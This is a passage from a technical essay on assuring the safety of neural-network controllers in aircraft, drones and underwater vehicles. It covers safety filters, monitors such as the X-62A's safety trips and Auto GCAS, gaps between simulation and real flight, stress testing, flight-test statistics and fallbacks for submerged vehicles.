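where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The spare height may shrink quickly while there is plenty of it, but only slowly when little is left, and it may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. Let u be the upward acceleration. The height falls at rate v and the descent speed falls at rate u, so dh/dt = −v + vu/40. Putting this into the condition gives

u ≥ 40(1 − αh/v)

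With α at 0.5 and a descent of 100 metres a second, the filter's demands rise as the aircraft gets lower:

| Height | Spare height | Least upward acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 325 m | 200 m | 0 (the descent may continue but not speed up) |
| 225 m | 100 m | 20 m/s² |
| 125 m | 0 | 40 m/s² (full pull-up) |

The filter picks the command closest to the network's output among those that satisfy the condition. If the network's command already pulls the aircraft up hard enough, the filter leaves it unchanged. A larger α makes the filter intervene later and more sharply. With α at 5, for example, the aircraft could hold a steady descent down to 145 metres.

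Finding a suitable h is the difficult part, because the vehicle must always have a command available that satisfies the condition. In this example it does, because the required acceleration never exceeds 40 m/s² while h is zero or more. Height alone would not work as h, because a pull-up changes the speed before the height. Hobbs and colleagues add that these filters need more computing than a switch and, in their comparison, kept the vehicle slightly further from the limit. The Robotarium, a laboratory whose robots outside users control over the internet, uses such a filter to stop them colliding, so its operators don't have to check each user's code.

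### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A, a modified F-16 that trained networks have flown in mock combat, has a monitor much older than the networks. The Air Current reported that its "safety trips" date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The Air Force upgraded much of the jet's hardware and software in 2022 so that it could run machine-learning models, but did not change the safety trips.

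Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, told The Air Current that things "still look like they're going bad initially" after a trip and then slowly improve. He said that every test flight had still counted as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary flying in an F-16. This arrangement suits research because engineers can load an uncertified network and still rely on protections that have been in use for more than two decades. An uncrewed jet has no pilot aboard to take over, so it would need a substitute for the last step.

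### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US fighters is the best evidence that a monitor with full authority over an aircraft can work in daily service, although it has no learned part. The main controller it monitors is a human pilot, who can lose consciousness in a hard turn or fly into the ground while fixated on a target.

Auto GCAS predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer. If the path would enter the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot in Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of the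 dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and Air Force Magazine reported that it saved two pilots within four months. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while *Auto GCAS*, from its manufacturer Lockheed Martin, claims 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. According to the laboratory, flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. The saves are persuasive because each involved an actual aircraft that would probably have crashed. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent and the hours it has flown.

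Its designers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system must not activate during landing or refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. Pilots can interrupt it or switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order of priorities was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

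To define a nuisance activation, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an activation is nuisance-free if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the manoeuvre would still clear the ground.

In the dive at 100 metres a second, the aircraft descends 150 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the monitor should act between 225 and 375 metres. All the allowances for slow actuators and faulty altimeters have to fit into that band. The combined errors above required 346 metres, which leaves 29 metres to spare. If the errors required more than 375 metres, the designer would have to choose between annoying pilots and sometimes acting too late. When a network is flying instead of a pilot, unnecessary takeovers would still interrupt the mission.

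### Training with the monitor on or off

Engineers can also run the monitor while a network learns, so that the vehicle does not crash during trial and error, but this could make the network dependent on the monitor. To test this, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers by reinforcement learning. The simulated tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. To dock, the spacecraft had to come within 20 metres of its target at no more than 0.2 metres a second.

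The researchers repeated each setup with ten random starting points, because luck has a large effect on this kind of training. They then tested each finished controller 100 times, both with and without the monitor. These are the success rates for one learning algorithm and one type of monitor:

| Task | Penalty in training when the monitor stepped in | Tested with monitor | Tested without monitor |
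|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, many controllers came to depend on the monitor. A likely reason is that the monitor had always slowed the spacecraft, so they never had to learn to brake. Penalising controllers when the monitor intervened made dependence less common but did not prevent it. Whether a particular controller became dependent varied with its random starting point.

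Across all the experiments, Hamilton and colleagues got the most consistent results by training controllers without a monitor and penalising them for breaking limits. That is possible in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. Where training has to be safe, they recommend using a monitor and penalising the controller each time it intervenes. The best type of monitor for learning was a simple switch with a boundary worked out in advance. They attribute this to the switch intervening only at the last moment, which leaves the controller more room to explore.

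*Learning When to Act* (2026), a later study, found a benefit from the monitor. It trained controllers for a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a quadrotor drone to decide what the next command should be and how long to wait before sending it. Without the monitor and its penalty, the average wait on the drone fell from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds, and the drone strayed much further from its target state.

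The results are compatible, because Hamilton and colleagues tested what happens when a controller loses a monitor it trained with, while *Learning When to Act* compared systems designed with and without one. A network can perform better with a monitor and still be dangerous without it. Such dependence weakens the calculation above, because a network that relies on its monitor may give dangerous commands far more often than once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor would have to be correspondingly more reliable. Engineers can measure this dependence before release by running the network in a simulator with the monitor switched off.

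### Shared sensors and hazards without a limit

The monitor often uses the same sensors as the network. Suppose both rely on one height sensor that gives a believable but false reading once in 100,000 hours. The network then flies the aircraft too low, and the monitor detects nothing wrong. If every such fault caused a crash, the crash rate would be 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure, however good the monitor's code was.

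Engineers can give the monitor a separate sensor, or at least check that readings arrive on time and have plausible values. Auto GCAS does not activate if it detects a failure in a system it depends on, because a faulty attitude reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Shutting down is reasonable when a pilot is still flying the aircraft, but an uncrewed vehicle needs a backup that works without the failed sensor, such as a weight that a submersible can drop to float up. Under water, it is hard for a monitor that keeps a vehicle out of a forbidden area to avoid depending on a position estimate that drifts, so its margin has to grow until the next position fix.

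Other hazards have no obvious limit to monitor. A network that makes a perfect landing on a taxiway stays within every limit on speed, pitch and descent rate. F3269's coverage rule prohibits operation where no monitor can detect the misbehaviour, but engineers can apply it only to hazards they have thought of. Sometimes they can replace a vague danger with a measurable one. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center project for an uncrewed cargo aircraft that would fly over unpopulated land. Its monitor checks whether the aircraft has crossed a boundary, rather than judging every decision on board, and if so ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated area. When the prediction itself is uncertain, engineers can use past errors to set the margin. Researchers have tried this method, called conformal prediction, on an underwater vehicle.

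### Unsafe backups and rapid switching

The backup can also cause an accident. Pulling up hard could stall a slow aircraft, and floating up is dangerous under ice or a ship. One solution is to prove the backup safe. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) describes a formally verified fallback controller for avoiding aircraft collisions. Another is to let the network act only while the computer has a complete escape path that it has already checked. If the backup fails to find a new path, the vehicle follows the last checked one. Hobbs and colleagues note that this method works even with an unproven backup, such as another neural network. The guarantee still depends on an accurate model of how the vehicle moves.

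Two backups can also conflict. For example, an aircraft may need to pull up to avoid the ground when doing so would carry it out of its permitted area. Some systems deal with the most urgent danger first and accept the lesser violation. A combined system can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both the ground and the boundary, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

Finally, if the network keeps steering towards a limit and the backup keeps steering away, a simple switch may alternate between them several times a second. This wears out actuators and can make a vehicle unstable even if each controller would be stable by itself. One remedy is to set different thresholds for taking over and handing back. In the dive, the backup might take over at 350 metres but return control only above 500. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, and a control barrier function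 avoids sudden switches. None of these remedies helps if the network keeps steering back to the same limit. Kouskoulas and colleagues warn that the two controllers can interfere with each other so much that the vehicle makes no progress towards its goal, which is why they also began trying to verify the network itself.

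## Simulation and flight tests

Proofs and monitors both depend on a model of how the vehicle moves, and reinforcement learning depends on one even more. A controller that learns by trial and error crashes often at first, so engineers train it in a simulator, where crashes do no damage and a day of computing can cover years of flying. The controller therefore learns to fly the simulated vehicle, and flight tests show how well that skill carries over to the real one. These tests are far too short to show that fatal failures are as rare as airliner rules require.

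### How a simulator can mislead a controller

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) attributes the gap between simulation and flight mainly to two causes. A real vehicle does not move exactly as the simulated one does, and its sensors report its position with errors. Training can make the gap more dangerous because it favours whatever behaviour scores best in the simulator, even if that behaviour leaves no margin for error.

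Delay is a simple example. Suppose a submarine's controller corrects a fraction k of its depth error x at each step:

x_next = x − kx

In a simulator without delay, training for speed leads to k = 1, which removes the whole error in one step. Now suppose that on the real boat each depth reading arrives one step late:

x_next = x − k × x_previous

With k at 1, a boat that starts 1 metre too deep reaches its target depth after one step. The next command still uses the old reading, so it takes the boat 1 metre too shallow. The boat then keeps swinging between 1 metre too deep and 1 metre too shallow, and a larger k would make the swings grow. If the simulator includes the delay, the best k is about 0.25, which settles the delayed boat fastest but is slower than necessary on a boat without delay.

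The mismatch can also lie in the ordinary controller below the network. *BVR Sim* (2026) describes a simulator for long-range air combat in which a network gives tactical commands and a separate low-level controller carries them out. Its developers trained a network only on a simulated F-16, then had it fly five types of aircraft, each in 960 fights against the same opponent. They did this twice, once with the low-level controller adjusted to each aircraft and once with the F-16's settings for all five.

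| Aircraft | Fights won, controller adjusted | Fights won, F-16 settings |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 53% | 53% |
| F-15 | 47% | 25% |
| F/A-18 | 22% | 2% |
| F-22 | 80% | 0% |
| F-4N | 32% | 26% |

Both columns show results for the same network. Training a second network on all five aircraft raised the average win rate from 47% to 55% with adjusted controllers, but with F-16 settings that network won less than 1% of its fights in the F-22. The developers recovered only summary results from an old experiment, so the exact percentages might change with another training run. Even so, a network that wins most of its fights in one configuration can lose all of them after a change to software that it receives no information about.

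### Narrowing the gap

Engineers often randomise the physics. Before each training run, the simulator picks a new mass, drag, wind and level of sensor noise from a chosen range, and the training program looks for the weights w that maximise the average score:

J(w) = average of R(w, ξ) over all ξ

Here ξ is one random set of conditions and R is the total score the controller earns in them. Engineers add delay in the same way, by holding back each simulated reading for a short and perhaps random time. In the submarine example, training on a mixture of boats with and without delay would produce a controller that works on both but is ideal for neither. The width of the range is hard to choose because a wide range makes the controller cautious, while a narrow one may exclude the real vehicle.

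Engineers can instead measure how the real vehicle differs from the simulated one and correct the simulator. Kaufmann and colleagues did this with Swift, a racing drone that has two trained parts. One network finds the corners of the racing gates in camera images, which helps conventional software to work out the drone's position. A second network, with two layers of 128 neurons, takes in the drone's state and the position of the next gate. Its outputs are the total thrust and the rates of rotation, and an ordinary inner loop converts these into motor commands. The researchers trained the second network as follows:

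1. They trained it for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.
2. They flew the drone over the real course in three full runs, about 50 seconds in all, while cameras around the track recorded its exact position.
3. They compared the recordings with the onboard position estimates and with the simulator's predictions of how the drone would accelerate.
4. They added the differences to the simulator. Errors in the position estimates varied from run to run, so the simulator drew them at random. Errors in the predicted acceleration mostly repeated, so the simulator applied them as fixed corrections.
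5. They trained the network for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.

A second round of the same procedure changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested Swift and three other controllers in simulations with realistic aerodynamics, realistic position errors or both. None of the other three, including one trained with randomised physics, completed a lap. The researchers concede that the comparison was not entirely fair, because only Swift had benefited from the flight data. When they gave every controller the same model of the position errors, the others improved, but only Swift reliably finished the course.

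This favours measured corrections over guessed ones for one drone on one track. However, the corrections depend on the drone, its sensors and the surroundings, so a new site would need new recordings. Flight data also correct the simulator only in conditions the vehicle has flown in. Nobody is likely to record 50 seconds of flight data from an airliner in a deep stall, so the simulator remains least checked in the most dangerous situations.

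### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers can also use a simulator to find failures after training, but testing with random disturbances is a slow way to find rare ones. If a controller crashes only when three severe gusts come in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 100, an engineer should expect about one crash in a million runs.

Adaptive stress testing, which researchers developed to look for near-collisions in the ACAS X system, uses a second program to choose the disturbances. At each step, this program picks a gust, a sensor error or a movement by another aircraft, and it learns from the outcome of each simulated run. Its score for a run of n steps is

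S = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ − M

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the disturbances it picked. M is zero if the vehicle fails. If the vehicle survives, M is a large penalty that grows with its distance from failure, which guides the search towards near misses and then towards failures. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the highest score goes to the most probable sequence that ends in a failure.

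An aircraft might hit the ground after one extreme gust with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or after three moderate gusts in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The first sequence scores ln(1/10,000), or −9.2, and the second scores 3 × ln(1/10), or −6.9. The moderate gusts are ten times as likely, so the search ranks them higher and the engineer knows which problem to fix first.

The method is much better at finding faults than at certifying that a controller has none, because the program tries only a small share of the possible sequences. The probability of the sequence it finds is also lower than the total probability of failure, since other sequences may end in a crash too. An engineer still has to check that the failure comes from the controller and not from an error in the simulated physics.

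### NASA's adaptive F-15

In the 2000s, long before the X-62A programme, NASA tested an adaptive neural network controller in a modified full-size F-15 fighter. The network kept changing its weights in flight and added corrections to a conventional control system. Engineers locked one of the horizontal tail surfaces to imitate damage, and pilots then flew in formation with the network on and off.

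The network generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch, but pilots tended to set off oscillations in roll, in which their corrections fell out of step with the aircraft's movement. An adaptive controller changes how the aircraft responds while the pilot is adjusting to it, so engineers cannot judge the network by testing it without a pilot.

### Station-keeping balloons

Loon, an Alphabet company that supplied internet access from stratospheric balloons, ran a controlled comparison between a learned controller and a conventional one. A Loon balloon could steer only by rising or sinking into a wind blowing in a useful direction, and it had accurate wind data only for where it was or had just been. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues trained a network to make these altitude decisions, which belong to the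 outer loop. Candido's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the network learned from tens of millions of simulated hours and flew inside a safety layer.

In July 2019, two balloons flew near each other over Peru without human intervention. The network controlled one, and StationSeeker, Loon's older hand-designed algorithm, controlled the other. The network kept its balloon closer to a device on the ground throughout the test. Each controller flew only one balloon, so the result could have been luck. Loon then ran a longer experiment over the Pacific, where a newer version of the network guided a group of balloons for 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours, with the aim of keeping them within 50 kilometres of a fixed point. Loon chose a location where StationSeeker already performed very well.

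The network kept its balloons in range more often and used less power. StationSeeker tended to steer balloons straight for the target, overshoot and turn back, while the network let them drift more slowly to keep them inside the circle. Loon then used the learned controller in regular service until the company closed in 2021.

Candido was not a neutral observer, since he was Loon's chief technology officer and helped to write the research paper, but he had also spent years working on the algorithm that the network outperformed. The experiment is good evidence that the network navigated better, because every hour of flight added to the measurements of distance and power. It is much weaker evidence about rare dangerous commands, because a balloon sent to a bad height usually just drifts out of range, which reduces internet coverage, and the safety layer guarded against worse outcomes.

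### Drone races against human champions

Swift raced three champion pilots on an indoor track with seven gates. Each pilot had a week to practise, and all the drones had the same weight, shape and motors. The first drone to complete three laps won.

| Opponent | Races | Swift won | Swift lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 | 3 |
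| Total | 25 | 15 | 10 |

Swift also flew the fastest race, in 17.5 seconds, while Vanover's best time was 18.0 seconds. Of Swift's ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two came from flying too slowly. Swift therefore lost 8 of its 25 races (32%) to collisions. The 95% confidence interval for that share is wide, about 15% to 54%, because there were so few races.

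Swift collided with opponents because its network had no information about the other drone. It flew for the fastest expected time even when it was well ahead, whereas a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash. Training penalised hitting a gate, and a heavier penalty would probably have produced a slower and safer drone. Human pilots also cope with crashes and changes in lighting, but Swift had not been trained to recover from a crash, and a change in lighting could make it fail.

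Swift and the human pilots each had advantages. Swift responded in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for an expert pilot, and could measure its own acceleration, which a pilot standing beside the track cannot feel. The pilots' cameras supplied 120 images a second, compared with 30 from Swift's camera.

Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots* reports that the researcher Guido de Croon expected wind, changing light, less distinct gates and other drones to cause serious difficulty. In April 2025, a team from his university, Delft, beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi with a network that commanded the motors directly, without a conventional inner loop. This result extends the evidence to a different track and a more fully learned controller, but racing still rewards speed and allows crashes that would be unacceptable with people nearby.

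### The simulated dogfights of 2020

The US military research agency DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to develop software that could fly a fighter in a dogfight (combat within sight of the opponent). Its first major test was the AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, which Johns Hopkins APL's *AI-Piloted Aviation* describes as a virtual contest between eight teams.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry, which came second. One network chose among three others that the team had trained for different parts of a fight. The chosen network sent aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle commands to the simulated F-16's normal flight control system 50 times a second, so a conventional inner loop still kept the aircraft stable.

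Each fight lasted up to five minutes. An aircraft damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone ahead of the nose, from 500 to 3,000 feet away, and did more damage at closer range. An aircraft that descended below 1,000 feet lost. The Lockheed Martin software beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, and the overall winner also defeated an experienced F-16 pilot.

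The simulator left out much of what makes a dogfight difficult. It gave each network the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, so the networks did not have to search the sky or deal with sensor noise. A collision could not injure anyone. Five wins are also a small sample. A pilot who could win 45% of such fights would lose all five about one time in 20.

### The X-62A's first flights under learned control

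In December 2022, the software moved to the X-62A, the modified F-16. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, split between DARPA's programme and the laboratory's own programme on longer-range combat. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), four teams supplied the dogfighting software. The opponents and weapons in these flights were simulated.

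A safety pilot was aboard to take control if anything went wrong. DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulated results. DARPA did not list the differences. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that engineers could fly its software, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours, because safety trips protected the aircraft whichever version was running.

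### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the official account, describes how the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 in 2023. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. It began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, or 1.1 seconds from meeting if that was their closing speed.

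The safety pilots could disconnect the software independently, but Kohler reports that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but it does not show how often the automatic safety trips disconnected the software. The announcement also gives no record of wins and losses.

Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes a training league in which the contractor's software fought millions of simulated dogfights a day against increasingly capable opponents. This resembles adaptive stress testing, but the opponents exploit any weakness, not just the most likely one. Before a flight, the company expected its software to win more than 90% of the simulated fights it began on the attack and to be shot down in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. It then ran ground tests of the software on the aircraft's hardware.

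Shield AI acknowledges that simulation did not match flight exactly. In early flights, the safety pilots found that the software closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule tying closing speed to distance, and engineers built it into the training. The company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety but gives no figures.

The live tests also had stricter rules than the 2020 simulations. Shield AI lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a separation of at least 1,000 feet. In the 2020 simulator, an aircraft did the most damage between 500 and 1,000 feet from its opponent, so training software on that score alone would have strongly rewarded breaking the separation rule.

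In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A while the software flew it at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The flight showed official confidence in the aircraft and its safety pilots, but one more flight added little evidence about failure rates.

### Missile evasion and live intercepts in 2026

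Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026 that its software had flown the X-62A in tests of missile evasion. According to company figures reported by The Aviationist, the software trained on billions of simulated missions and completed more than 100 test points in flight. A test point is one planned manoeuvre or condition, and a single flight can include many. The company claims that the skill transferred robustly from simulation to flight, but it does not define "robust". The Aviationist notes that it is unclear whether the team flew once after training or alternated between the two. The tests also included new monitoring software that compares the aircraft's behaviour in flight and in simulation, which could help engineers measure the difference directly.

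In April 2026, the Test Pilot School replaced simulated target data with a real sensor. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the software received live data from an infrared pod and directed the X-62A to intercept another aircraft. The official account does not give the number of intercepts, but Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 in eight flights against a crewed T-38 jet.

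Using live sensors removed one of the largest simplifications of the earlier tests. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that engineers normally simulate sensor inputs to study one problem at a time, because real data are noisy and incomplete. Lockheed Martin's announcement reports 27 successful intercepts but not how many the software attempted, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

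The next tests use ordinary F-16s. In July, DARPA (2026) reported that software was flying an F-16 fitted with a conversion kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. A pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and automatic control. Having several such aircraft will let engineers collect flight hours faster than they could with the single X-62A.

### What failure-free hours can prove

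Flight hours limit the failure rate that a test can demonstrate. Suppose that a system fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour. The probability that it gets through n hours without a failure is

P = e^(−λn)

To find the 95% upper bound, an engineer looks for the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. Setting P to 0.05 gives λn = ln 20 = 2.996, so

λ ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works for separate trials, such as landings, if there are more than about 30 of them. Here is what it gives for several amounts of testing, on the assumption that nothing failed:

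| Failure-free testing | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 17 hours | 0.18 an hour, or about one failure in 6 hours |
| 300 hours | One in 100 hours |
| 3,000 hours | One in 1,000 hours |
| 3 million hours | One in a million hours |
| 3 billion hours | One in a billion hours |

The first row corresponds to the X-62A's early tests. Trimble reports in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* that the four teams' tests in December 2022 lasted 17 hours. Even if the aircraft flew the whole time, a record with no failures would be compatible with a failure every six hours. The true rate may be far lower, but 17 hours of testing is too little to show that. A single failure would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

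The calculation is also valid only if the system stays the same. The X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 flights and flew programs from several developers, so the combined flight hours are not a long test of one controller. Rapid changes help researchers fix faults quickly, but each new version starts with little flight experience of its own.

Test conditions matter as much as flight hours. Test teams choose the airspace, weather and manoeuvres, and 3,000 hours in calm air are little evidence of how a controller would handle icing. Hours flown by balloons in the same winds are not fully independent, so they may provide less evidence than their total suggests.

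Simulated hours alone cannot fill the gap. Three billion failure-free hours in a simulator would bound the failure rate of only the simulated aircraft. If the simulator left out a sensor fault that causes a crash once in 100,000 hours, the real aircraft's crash rate would be 10,000 times the one-in-a-billion limit, and more hours in that simulator would not reveal the fault.

Flight tests are much better at checking whether a simulator predicts common events correctly. Suppose the simulator predicts that a jet will come within 1,500 feet of its opponent on one pass in ten. If the true figure is one in five, 100 real passes will usually expose the error, because the engineers will see about 20 close passes instead of 10. Tests of this size can also show which of two controllers performs better, as Loon's did, and reveal frequent faults such as the overaggressive gun approach.

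Flight tests can also support a design with a monitor. The earlier example of run-time assurance allowed the network one potentially fatal command in 1,000 hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a network meets that target takes 3,000 hours without a dangerous command, roughly the time Loon flew over the Pacific. Engineers would have to fly one frozen version in representative conditions and count every dangerous command that the monitor blocked.

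## Sea trials and the loss record of underwater vehicles

Engineers testing a controller in flight can usually watch the aircraft and communicate with it by radio. They cannot do either for long when a vehicle is submerged. Its messages may be late, short or missing, so the vehicle has to handle its own emergencies.

### Radio, sound and position under water

Sea water conducts electricity and so absorbs radio waves. At low frequencies, the strength of a wave falls to 37% of its starting value over a distance of about

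d = 250/√f

where d is in metres and f is the frequency in cycles a second. At a million cycles a second, in the AM broadcast band, d is 25 centimetres. Navies broadcast to submarines at around 20,000 cycles a second, where d is 1.8 metres, so 0.4% of the field strength is left 10 metres down. Those broadcasts are slow and go only one way, because a submarine cannot carry an antenna big enough to reply at that frequency. Satellite navigation signals lose most of their strength in the first couple of centimetres.

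Sound travels far underwater, but slowly. Over 15 kilometres, a question and its answer take 20 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 3 metres a second covers 60 metres. If its sonar detects a net 50 metres ahead, the vehicle reaches the net in 17 seconds, before an answer could arrive even if it were sent immediately. A vehicle that can hover could stop and wait, but a torpedo-shaped vehicle steers with fins that need water flowing past them, so it can't steer once it stops.

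The link is also too slow for a supervisor to watch through the vehicle's camera. An uncompressed colour picture only 256 pixels square holds about 1.6 million bits, and would take more than five minutes to send at 5,000 bits a second, a reasonable rate for a long-range acoustic link.

Without satellite positioning, the vehicle estimates its position from its measured speed and heading, and errors accumulate as it travels. If it travelled at 1.5 metres a second for six hours, or 32 kilometres, a compass error of half a degree would put it about 280 metres to one side of its estimated position.

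### Surfacing, settling and turning back

When something fails in open water, an uncrewed vehicle can usually drop a weight, float up and call for help by satellite. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical set of rules for a simulated inspection vehicle. The vehicle surfaces if its battery is low or a sensor fails. It turns back if it strays too far or has only just enough charge to get home. If it loses the pipe it is following, it circles until it finds the pipe again. These ordinary written rules are ranked by urgency and work like the backup controllers in run-time assurance.

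A vehicle that drops its weight to surface under ice rises until it hits the underside of the ice, where it has no satellite contact and a ship cannot get to it. Dropping the weight may therefore turn a minor fault into a loss. The vehicle has to travel back to open water instead, which requires working propulsion and a usable position estimate, and either may be what failed.

Surfacing near an enemy reveals the vehicle's position and lets someone else pick it up. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel took a US Navy ocean glider from the surface of the South China Sea while an American ship was nearby to recover it. Settling on the seabed avoids this, but only works where the water is shallow enough for the hull to withstand the pressure. The vehicle must also be able to leave the bottom on its remaining battery charge, possibly from soft mud.

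The safe fallback depends on the mission. An engineer who certifies a fallback for a survey in a bay has to start again for a survey under an ice shelf, even if the vehicle and its learned parts stay the same.

### Learned steering in tanks, a pond and a bay

*CORL-AUV* (2026) reports a sea test of learned steering. In a relatively calm part of Lameshur Bay, in the US Virgin Islands, a small vehicle ran a U-shaped course of three 4-metre legs. The researchers had trained controllers with three different models of water drag, and the vehicle ran the course five times with each controller. It measured its speed with a sonar aimed at the seabed and corrected its position estimate whenever its camera detected a printed marker on the bottom.

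The scored course totals about 60 metres for each controller. Even five clean runs would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a controller that fails on 45% of runs. The trial shows that the training carried over to salt water on a calm day, but it provides almost no evidence of how often the controller would fail in a current or a swell.

Other tests on real vehicles used more sheltered water. *Learning to Swim* (2024) describes a network that replaces the inner control loop by turning movement commands directly into thruster settings. Its developers trained it in minutes, in a simulator that ran many copies of the vehicle at once with randomised physics, then tested it in a small tank without further tuning. The vehicle recovered from hard pushes, although nobody had given the network the vehicle's exact centre of mass or buoyancy. It also settled slightly away from its target, an error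 that the developers hope to remove by letting the network adapt in operation. They compared the network with a conventional controller that they describe as naively tuned by hand, which is a weak baseline.

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023) made a fairer comparison, between two conventional controllers with the same structure. In one, a learned component adjusted the settings while the vehicle moved. The other had fixed settings, chosen to be optimal for a model of the vehicle. The learned version performed notably better on the real vehicle, even though it had been trained on a model of a different vehicle.

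In *AquaOrbit* (2026), a vehicle circled a target in a pond 5 metres long, 3 metres wide and 1.8 metres deep. Circling is in one respect harder than docking, which ends when the vehicle arrives. A circling vehicle has to keep moving sideways around a target that may itself move, and find the target again whenever it leaves the camera's view.

A learned controller might make an underwater vehicle safer when thrusters or fins fail and it has to surface with whatever still works. *Cross-platform Learning-based Fault Tolerant Surfacing Controller for Underwater Robots* (2025) reports trials in which a real robot had to surface with different combinations of its actuators disabled. The learned controller succeeded in 24 of 28 trials and the conventional one in 8 of 14, and the robot stayed steadier under learned control. Four failures in 28 trials is still a poor record for a last resort. The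 comparison between the controllers is promising but unsettled, because a gap this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time if the two were equally good.

Claims about rough water are based on simulation. *Never too Prim to Swim* (2025), whose full title includes "extreme sea conditions", uses a computer model of a 1.6-metre survey craft in a simulated part of the East China Sea no deeper than 60 metres.

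One proposal for crewed submarines applies a learned controller to the reactor. If a coolant pump fails, the safety system may drop the control rods and shut the reactor down, which protects the reactor but can leave a submerged boat short of power. The alternative is natural circulation, in which hot water rises and cooler water sinks without a pump, so the reactor can keep supplying limited power. The flow is hard to describe with the usual equations, and it changes when the boat pitches. Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, of the University of Sheffield and Rolls-Royce, trained a controller for these conditions in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*. They also tested how the controller coped with errors in the simulation, and fitted a simpler, readable model to its behaviour so that engineers could see what it had learned. They did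 all of this on a simplified model of one cooling loop.

### Checking a learned obstacle-avoidance controller

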